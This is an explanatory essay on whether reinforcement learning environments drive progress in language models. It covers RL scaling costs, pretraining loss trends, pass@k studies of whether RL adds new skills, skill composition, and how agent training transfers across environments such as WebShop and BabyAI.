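In another 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated the return on spending more compute on RL. He worked from charts that OpenAI had published for o1. They plot accuracy against the compute used for RL, and separately against the compute the model spent thinking before it answered. Accuracy rose about half as fast with each tenfold increase in RL. Matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking would therefore take about 10,000 times as much RL. Other researchers had estimated that 1,000 times as much thinking is worth about 100 times as much pretraining. Together these give

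$$(10^3)^2 = 10^6,$$

so a lab would need a million times as much RL to get the benefit of 100 times as much pretraining, which is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next.

Labs could afford the early increases because RL started as a tiny part of the cost of training. Once a lab spends as much on RL as on pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL spending multiplies the total cost by 5.5.

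The million-fold figure is extrapolated a long way from a few charts. Part of the reason extra compute yields so little is that models tend to write longer attempts as RL goes on. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps, which would by itself halve the gain per tenfold increase in compute. A trainer could then get more from the same compute by keeping attempts short. Choosing tasks near a 50% pass rate would also help, since each attempt at such a task carries about seven times as much information as one at a 2% pass rate. But a lab can only choose if it has plenty of tasks, so environments still matter when compute is limited.

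### Would better environments beat the trend?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) in response to people who kept telling him that labs had so far scaled up RL with poor environments, so capabilities would jump once they got good ones. Greenblatt agreed that better environments would matter a great deal over the next year or two. But he didn't expect them to push progress above its existing trend, because labs had already been improving their environments in late 2024 and 2025, and the trend included the results. He argued that steady progress is the sum of many advances that each feel enormous inside a lab, and that it would slow down without them.

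Greenblatt argued that even if labs had only just begun to take environments seriously, the net gain would be modest, because the people and money would come from other projects that were nearly as useful. Others expected a jump once AI systems could build environments themselves, but he thought this would come gradually, with models first helping people to make mediocre environments. He guessed that making a good new class of environment takes engineers a few days, and that models were perhaps three years from doing such work reliably on their own.

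Money didn't look like the obstacle. Greenblatt calculated that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. He estimated that the compute for training on one hard software task would cost $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, and thought it reasonable to spend a similar amount on building the task. A commenter on Redwood Research's copy of the essay thought labs would want about 10,000 attempts. At the same prices, the compute would cost $1,000 to $10,000, which would justify spending more on building each task.

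The argument is weakest where it assumes that labs already divide their effort sensibly. One reader objected that labs have too few people and too little capacity to test ideas, so a valuable improvement can go unused for a long time. Another pointed out that Anthropic took about a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI's early chatbots, and predicted that labs would start doing RL well only in 2026 or 2027.

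The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, allows a rough check. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. By the end of November, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) was citing an Epoch estimate of 16.6 points a year. Progress was therefore somewhat faster than the September trend implied, but far short of the sudden jump that Greenblatt was arguing against.

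Results for individual companies are less favourable to Greenblatt. In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that the index's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that this reflected a change at OpenAI. Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same one-time boost from large-scale RL at different dates. If so, Anthropic did speed up abruptly within months of Greenblatt's essay, but the industry's best score stayed near its trend because OpenAI had made the same move earlier. The data are sparse, and others attribute Anthropic's change to coding agents that help its researchers. Even if nostalgebraist is right, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the change came from better environments rather than more compute or better algorithms.

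A second measure rose faster than people had thought when Greenblatt wrote. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR originally found that this doubled every 7 months. The essay *METR Time Horizons* reports a newer estimate of about 3.5 months for recent models. Over three years, the older rate multiplies the horizon by about 35 and the newer one by more than 1,200. Greenblatt had extrapolated to month-long software tasks in three years, which now looks slow. But the new estimate covers models from 2024 and 2025, so much of the faster growth was under way before he wrote, and the estimate doesn't show that environments broke the trend.

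The kinds of tasks on which progress sped up may be more informative than the size of the speedup. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found none in the one it built from WeirdML, a test that gives a model only five chances to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools. Epoch suggests that this is because recent RL hasn't focused on this kind of set-up, though the evidence for that explanation is thin. If it is right, environments do limit progress in the sense that they determine which abilities improve, even if the overall index stays on its existing trend.

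### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy, thinks the need for so many environments is a sign that something is missing. He has invested in Mechanize, so his financial interest runs against this argument. In a June 2025 essay, he described how his video editors had become very good at their work by noticing small things, thinking about what the audience liked and improving their own routines. He argued that this would not have happened if someone had needed to build a separate RL environment for each part of the job. He also wrote that a model may learn a user's preferences over a long session but loses what it learned when the session ends.

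That December, Patel noted that a whole supply chain of companies was teaching models in advance to use web browsers and spreadsheets. Patel argued that this training is wasted effort if models will soon learn on the job as people do, without first practising with every program they might one day use. If models won't soon learn that way, then AI that can do most human work isn't close, however many environments labs buy.

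Patel's example came from a conversation with a biologist whose work includes looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. A model can learn to do this from labelled images, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a job contains many small judgements like this one, which change from day to day. Building a training pipeline for every one of them would cost more than it saved. Human workers are valuable partly because they don't need a separate training pipeline for each judgement.

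Models can be copied, which weakens the comparison with people. An accountant who learns a spreadsheet program is the only one who gains the skill, whereas a lab that trains a model gives the skill to every copy. An environment that costs $10,000 is cheap if a million users need what it teaches, so rehearsal can make economic sense even for a model that learns much worse than a person. This answers Patel's point about spreadsheets but not his point about one laboratory's slides, where the cost falls on a single user. How much it matters that models learn worse than people depends on how much of a job requires local knowledge rather than skills that many workplaces share.

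Patel also assumes that rehearsal in training and learning on the job are competing approaches. Barnett and colleagues, citing GPT-3 as a precedent, hope that practice in enough different environments will produce a model that adapts quickly to new ones. If this worked, today's environments would give models the ability Patel says they lack. However, adapting within one attempt is far short of improving over months of employment. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay asked whether an environment for a month-long job would have to run for a month, and how a simulation could reproduce all the people and systems that a worker deals with in that time. Ord's objection also applies most strongly to longer environments. Training on live use would avoid the need for a simulation but would create other difficulties.

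### The return of pretraining

The scarcity argument was stronger while OpenAI kept building new models, from o1 to the earlier GPT-5 releases, on the same pretrained model. In November 2026 OpenAI published data showing that it had stopped doing so.

The data concern *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the loss is

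$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that loss tracks the main source of AI progress. He writes that the field's many other methods are mostly ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists his loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

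*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's results for 13 models, all measured on the same unseen code from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times for the speedup, depending on how the trend is fitted (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

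In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, took the data as confirmation that pretraining isn't levelling off. He seems right, though the sevenfold figure partly reflects how slowly OpenAI had been moving before. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw calls it the "null hypothesis" that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved its problems around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's loss offers some support for this. Techkoll reports that it also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. If OpenAI was catching up, its recent gains would be weak evidence of how fast pretraining can improve from here.

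Those flat years are the best evidence for how much RL can do without better pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all its progress in that time came from later training and the move to reasoning models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to Pachocki, that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the RL stage at all. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on AECI, a capability index similar to Epoch's.

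| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining but lacked the reasoning models' large-scale RL, and it gained only 10 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to RL. Part of the rest came from letting the model think for longer before answering, and RL had taught it to use that time well. Most of the RL behind o1 used problems with checkable answers, which need little environment, so the table is better evidence for RL in general than for replicas of office software.

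Techkoll reports that three METR researchers wrote in a research note of 5 December that neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's own has a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss in February 2026. If loss alone determined capability, both indexes should have turned sharply upward then. The researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and that OpenAI's progress has shifted between this ability and prediction. Their hypothesis would explain why scores climbed while loss stood still, and why they didn't climb much faster once loss began to fall.

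Ivanov tried to measure how much of recent progress came from outside pretraining, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted each model's score on Epoch's index to its release date and the loss of the pretrained model underneath. With loss held fixed, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code or on web text, which eases one worry about OpenAI's code-only data. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models. It also doesn't isolate the effect of environments, because the 6.9 points include better RL algorithms, more thinking time and anything else that labs improved after pretraining.

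The revival of pretraining doesn't show that human text is no longer scarce, either. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer collections made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and the newer recipes 3.7 times. Much of that progress came from collecting more widely and filtering better, so labs were still finding ways to get more out of text. Although the experiments used far less compute than a frontier model needs, their results fit Mechanize's general bet that data matter more than clever design, but weaken its claim that the important data must now come from environments.

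Better pretraining changes which environments are useful for training. A stronger pretrained model will sometimes solve tasks that earlier models always failed, so it can start learning from them. It will also always solve some tasks that earlier models learned from, so those stop being useful. A lab whose pretraining is improving quickly therefore gets more from its hardest environments and has to replace its easy ones sooner.

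## Does reinforcement learning teach new skills or draw out existing ones?

Labs buy environments in the hope that practice will give models abilities they didn't learn from text. If RL only makes a model reliable at things it could already do now and then, new abilities will have to come from better pretraining. Researchers usually test whether RL adds abilities by giving a model many attempts at each task, both before RL (when it is called the *base model*) and after.

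### Counting success over many attempts

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds 5% of the time fails 64 times in a row with probability $0.95^{64} \approx 0.04$, so its pass@64 is about 96%. To measure pass@k, researchers make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ successes, and work out how often a random $k$ of those attempts would include a success:

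$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Pass@k with a large $k$ can distinguish between models that have the same average score. Suppose two models both score 5% on a test of 100 tasks. One solves every task 5% of the time, while the other always solves the same five tasks and never solves the rest. Their pass@64 scores are 96% and 5%, so RL has a great deal to draw out of the first model but almost nothing to draw out of the second.

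If RL only makes existing abilities reliable, the RL-trained model should lead at $k=1$ and the base model should catch up as $k$ grows. If RL adds abilities, the RL-trained model should keep some of its lead even at large $k$.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, and ran similar comparisons on code and on problems with images. The RL-trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each ($k=1$), but the base models solved more once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at $k=128$.

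They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of RL training, the model was nearly three times as likely to solve a problem on the first try, but there were also more problems it failed to solve in 256 tries. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve 23 of the 30 problems, while an RL-trained version could solve 19, all of which the base model could also solve.

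RL probably narrows a model because it reinforces whichever approach already succeeds most often, at the expense of rarer ones. RL-trained models give less varied answers. But when Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of an RL-trained model until its answers were as varied as the base model's, it still did worse than the base model at large $k$, so lost variety is only part of the explanation. By contrast, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its own base model across the whole range of $k$.

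These experiments used fairly small models and single-answer problems, and Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training or multi-step interaction with an environment might give a different result. *ProRL* (2025) tried longer and more varied training. According to a summary by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), *ProRL* argues that prolonged RL can train a model to solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling.

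### What a large k can show

A model with many attempts can get a right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind rare successes. Of the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. For the AIME, they removed the problems that the model could occasionally get right without reasoning, which left 18, and found the same pattern. Their coding results support the same finding, and code hardly ever passes a full set of tests by luck. Guessing therefore doesn't account for their finding, though the AIME check covered only a handful of problems.

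Failure is harder to interpret than success. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row probably has a success rate below 0.3%, but the rate needn't be zero, and almost any model would eventually produce almost any answer if given unlimited attempts. In these experiments, a "new" ability can therefore only mean one that was previously too rare to find in a realistic number of attempts. This is also the meaning that matters for training, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

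A high pass@k is also useful in practice only if something can pick out the successful attempt. A programmer with a good test suite can run a base model 256 times and keep the version that passes, but an agent that issues a refund or emails a customer gets one try. Even if RL only raised pass@1 to the level of the base model's pass@256, companies would have good reason to pay for it.

### Building new skills out of old ones

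RL could add a skill by combining skills the model already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that alter a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16 so that pretraining couldn't have covered them. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model what each function does. Then they ran RL on problems that required applying two functions in a row, rewarding only a correct final string, and tested the model on functions they had left out of the RL stage.

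After RL on problems with at most two functions, the model's accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems. RL on single functions left accuracy on three-function problems near zero. Accuracy on those problems also never exceeded 2.6% when a model was trained to imitate its own correct answers to two-function problems.

The pass@k curves match Yue and colleagues' findings on easy problems but not on hard ones. On problems with one or two functions, the RL-trained model's lead shrank as $k$ grew. On problems with five, it widened from 4 points at $k=1$ to about 25 at $k=1{,}024$. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the earlier studies used problems that didn't require the model to learn new skills. That is plausible, since the base model in the table above already had a pass@256 of 96% on MATH500, a standard set of math problems.

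Abdulsalam and colleagues controlled the pretraining as well. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, such as turning *ae* into *c* and *bc* into *a*. In the RL stage, it had to reduce a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens, which were too few to apply the rules one at a time on the harder problems. After thousands of training steps, the model began to merge rules, turning *bae* straight into *a*. The base model had solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each, while the RL-trained model could solve problems of that difficulty within 16 attempts. The result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Before RL, it rarely solved circuits too long for the step-by-step method, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 57 of 160 within 16 attempts.

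Here, RL added a set of valid shortcuts. The problems were hard only because of the token limit, so the base model might have solved many of them the slow way with more tokens. Still, nobody had shown the model those shortcuts, and it applied one of them correctly in 7 of 9 circuits even though training had never required it. A model trained to imitate its own successful attempts did worse because it copied invalid shortcuts that happened to appear in them. GRPO kept fewer invalid shortcuts, probably because it also learns from failed attempts.

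Models also seem to need practice at combining skills in more ordinary problems. *OMEGA* (2025) took pairs of mathematical skills and trained models on each skill separately. Their accuracy often exceeded 69% on each skill but stayed near zero on most problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained existing mathematics problems so that the answer to one fed into the next. Training on chains of two raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three to 69%, compared with 40% for RL on unchained problems. These figures are averages over a few attempts, so they can't show whether the base model would have caught up at large $k$. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) concludes that training data for tool-using agents should favour whole workflows with checkable results over drills on single tool calls; environments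 can provide such workflows.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine familiar skills, but only within limits. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model went from almost never solving programming problems that combine familiar skills to solving 60–70% of them, but stayed near zero on problems that called for a different kind of solution. Some combinations are also harder to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. The model mastered solutions that split evenly into two smaller parts earlier than long, lopsided ones, and some of the lopsided ones stayed unreliable.

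### How close the model must be already

Some experiments find limits on RL's ability to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL helped a model progress from two-part problems to longer ones if it had first seen worked two-part examples. Without those examples, RL achieved nothing, even though the model had mastered the parts. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand had models write programs from 119 basic operations. RL preserved the depth of combination that the models had learned from supervised fine-tuning but didn't increase it.

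Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers an explanation that covers most of these results. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the digits and adding three to the first one, and then ran identical RL on problems that mix the two. What varied was how many worked examples of mixed problems the model had seen before RL. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, which could already do each operation perfectly:

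| Mixed examples seen before RL | pass@1 before → after RL | pass@64 before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

With no mixed examples, the model never produced a complete solution, so RL had nothing to reinforce. With 100 mixed examples, it sometimes did, and RL then raised pass@64 as well as pass@1, which indicates an added ability. With 300, most of the gain was in reliability. A Gemma model improved from zero without any mixed examples, but Qu found that before RL it had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for RL to take it to 48%.

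This may also settle the disagreement between *Select and Improve* and Yuan and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues discarded every group in which all the attempts failed, so their training could only have worked if the model sometimes solved two-function problems by itself. Ma and Anand's result fits less well, because their models sometimes succeeded and RL still added no depth. Occasional success seems necessary for RL to add an ability, but it isn't always enough.

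Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied pretraining and RL separately. They pretrained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then ran RL on problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses. None of the RL runs improved pass@128 on problems of 2 to 10 operations, as Yue and colleagues would predict. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, improved pass@128 both at that length and at 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. RL on problems that were much too hard, or on ones the model already knew, didn't give the same gains. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range of difficulty the model's "edge of competence".

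Pretraining also had to include some material on the subject. When the word problems moved to a new setting, such as from zoo animals to schoolteachers, RL failed if 0.1% or less of the pretraining data came from that setting. It succeeded with 1%, even though those examples were all of the simplest kind. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that the arrangement of the pretraining data also mattered. Their model learned shortcuts if the data contained simplifying steps one after another, but not if it contained about as many of them scattered.

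The practitioners who told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3% were in effect also looking for tasks at the edge of a model's ability. RL moves that edge outward, but none of these experiments measured how far repeated rounds of RL could move it, which is what a lab spending heavily on environments would most like to know.

### When the task takes many steps

On long tasks, it is hard to tell whether training has drawn out an existing ability or created a new one. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It would complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts ($0.9^{100} \approx 0.000027$), so even with $k=1{,}024$ attempts it would almost certainly look incapable. At 98% per step, it would succeed 13% of the time. Training that only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do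 would therefore seem to have taught it a new task.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, looked for this effect in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a search tool. They used questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the agent must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. With a single attempt, the base model did slightly better than the RL-trained model. With 64 attempts of up to five rounds each, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the RL-trained model solved 81. Zhai and colleagues describe this gain as a genuine expansion of what the agent can do, but the RL-trained model solved only five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. A split that uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. A question that the base model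 answers correctly 1% of the time would also look unsolvable in more than half of all 64-attempt trials. From their own analysis of the mechanism, Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL shifted the agent towards strategies the base model already had.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence. They trained agents to write code, call tools, query databases and cross an icy grid with holes. On all four tasks, the RL-trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as $k$ grew.

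Zhu and colleagues put a base Qwen3-4B and its RL-trained version in identical situations and scored each model's next action. Surprisingly, the RL-trained model's individual steps were no better. It chose better in only 47% of situations in the coding task and 43% in the ice task. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, the RL-trained model did better in about two-thirds of cases. It also finished the coding task 38.5% of the time after such a mistake, against 22.9% for the base model. When the models had few turns, the RL-trained model's overall lead shrank and sometimes reversed, presumably because it had no time to recover.

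The 100-step calculation reaches the right conclusion but leaves out the skill that mattered most here, which was repairing mistakes rather than avoiding them. An agent can practise this only in an environment that shows it the consequences of its mistakes. The trained agent's individual actions weren't especially unlikely under the base model, but small differences in probability compound over an attempt. On terminal tasks, the RL-trained model gave its own successful attempts a probability about $10^{99}$ times as high as the base model did. That ratio depends on the exact wording of every thought and command, so it greatly exaggerates how rarely the base model would produce an equally good attempt.

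### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026 AI models proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models can't have recalled them. This rules out the crudest version of the sceptical view, that a trained model only repeats solutions from its training text. It doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, who never claimed that base models only repeat text. A new proof is largely a new arrangement of known techniques, and we don't yet know whether the base model could have found that arrangement in a feasible number of attempts.

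Nobody outside the labs can answer that, because the labs haven't disclosed how they trained these models. RL with proof checkers may explain most of their success. But pretraining was improving at the same time, and the OpenAI model that Pachocki linked to groundbreaking mathematics also predicted text much better than GPT-4. Longer reasoning and large numbers of parallel attempts could also explain some of the success. Zhang and colleagues built their small models from scratch because researchers can't know which skills a model had before RL if its pretraining data are secret. A lab could answer much of the question by giving the base model and the RL-trained model the same large number of attempts at the same theorems and publishing both results.

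## Does training in one environment help in another?

Nobody can copy every workplace, so labs that train agents in simulated offices and code repositories are relying on the skills to transfer to other settings. The most direct test of transfer is to train a model in a single environment and see how its scores change in others.

### Five environments, one at a time

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with five text-based environments. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a request. In SearchQA, it answers factual questions using a search engine. TextCraft is a Minecraft-style crafting game, ALFWorld simulates a household with chores such as heating or cleaning an object, and BabyAI is a grid world in which the agent moves around and picks things up. The environments also give different feedback. Only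 BabyAI lists the valid actions at each step, while ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens."

Xi and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B) that could already follow instructions. They trained a separate copy of each model in each environment, using GRPO with eight attempts per task, and then tested every copy in all five. These are the 7B model's average scores out of 100, with the results from the training environment in bold:

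| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

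On average, the 7B model gained about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.44 points in the others. The 3B model gained about 51 points in its training environment and 3.32 in the others.

The small average gain outside the training environment comes from large changes in both directions. Of the 7B model's 20 scores there, 15 rose and 5 fell, with changes ranging from +18.5 to −18.3 points. More than 60% of the total gain came from BabyAI, perhaps because an agent can improve there just by choosing sensibly from the list of valid actions. Without BabyAI, the average gain drops to about 1.7 points. Each environment had only 90 to 400 test tasks, so changes of a point or two may be noise.

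By contrast, the models generalized well within a single environment. Training the 7B model only on the easier half of the WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder half from 17.4 to 77.5. The model had clearly learned more than the answers to particular tasks, but most of what it learned was specific to WebShop.

### Help and harm in the web shop

The best and worst results both came from tests in WebShop. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07. Before training, the model tended to paste the shopper's whole request into the search box, which returned many irrelevant products. It then struggled to find the important details in long pages. After practising on factual questions, it searched for the key details and read the results more carefully.

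In the other direction, training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2 points, possibly because SearchQA also requires factual knowledge and accepts only exact answers. Agents trained in other environments also didn't learn to rewrite a failed query. Xi and colleagues describe one trained in ALFWorld that kept repeating nearly the same search until it failed.

Training in BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score to 10.25. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides. They say the agent came to depend on the list, got worse at planning for itself, and then couldn't produce valid actions in WebShop, which has no such list. If they are right, a feature that makes one environment easier to learn in can make the agent worse in others.

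Dependence on the list of valid actions may be part of the cause, but their other results suggest it can't be all of it. The 3B model trained in the same BabyAI environment with the same list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. The 7B model also improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld after BabyAI training, although neither environment lists valid actions.

Liu and colleagues saw harm much more often in their four text-based worlds, which also included WebShop and ALFWorld. In their main comparison, 16 of 18 scores outside the training environment fell. The environments that did least harm weren't the most realistic ones. After training in ALFWorld, their model's success rate in WebShop dropped from 34.4% to 15.2%, whereas Xi and colleagues' model gained almost 6 points there. Liu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, whose success rate in WebShop was near zero until a short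 round of RL there, and a newly acquired skill may be easier to lose. Whether one environment helps with another therefore depends on the model as well as on the two environments.

### Training in several environments in turn

A lab that keeps buying environments will want to use new ones to train a model that has already trained in others. This risks *forgetting*, where later training damages what the model learned earlier. Xi and colleagues tested for this by training the 7B model in one environment until it stopped improving, then in another, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments.

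Training in a second environment lowered the model's score in the first by only 2 points on average. When the model trained in WebShop and then TextCraft, for example, its WebShop score fell from 86.50 to 86.32. The largest drop was in TextCraft, where the score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after training in SearchQA.

Training in one environment first didn't help the model much in a second, either. In Xi and colleagues' full results, two-stage training scored higher than training in the second environment alone in only 5 of the 20 pairs, and it was 2.3 points lower on average. They nonetheless say that two-stage training generally matches or beats training in the second environment alone.

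Skills gained as a side effect of training in another environment were more easily lost. Training in TextCraft raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 38.3, but a second stage in BabyAI lowered it to 23.0. The order of training also affected scores in environments the model had never trained in. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score of 40.6, while the reverse order gave 25.0.

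Xi and colleagues also trained a model on a random mixture of tasks from all five environments. Training in the five environments one after another gave final scores similar to the mixture's in the few orders they tried, although the model forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA over these longer sequences. A lab can therefore probably add an environment later without repeating all the earlier training.

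Liu and colleagues found an easy way to reduce the damage that RL in one environment does to a model's skills in another. Before RL, they fine-tuned their model on recorded attempts from three environments, including WebShop. The WebShop recordings were the model's own attempts, including failures. RL in Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, then reduced the model's WebShop success rate by 11%, compared with 56% without the fine-tuning. But the protection covered only the environments in the recordings, which didn't include Sokoban. RL in WebShop lowered the Sokoban success rate by 36% in the fine-tuned model, but barely changed it without the fine-tuning.

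### From mathematics to other subjects

Researchers have also looked for transfer between school-like subjects, where the model reads a question and answers it. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their pre-RL versions. After RL, the models scored an average of 2.87 points higher in the subjects they had trained on and 3.19 points lower in others. A few extreme cases strongly affect these averages. Three models lost more than 23 points each outside their training subjects, and without them the average change there would have been slightly positive. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the subjects they had trained on.

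In controlled runs, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics, one on code, and one on questions that need specialist knowledge. Mathematics training also helped with code, but both mathematics and code training lowered scores on a group of tests covering law, medicine and finance. During the mathematics run, the gap between gains in mathematics and gains elsewhere grew and then levelled off.

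Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, reached the more hopeful conclusion that RL on mathematics can improve other skills. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with RL on mathematics problems alone. Its average score rose from 30% to 51% on tests of science, code, planning and medicine, and from 46% to 53% on tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Another copy, trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same problems, improved almost as much in mathematics, but its average on the tests that need little reasoning fell to 21%.

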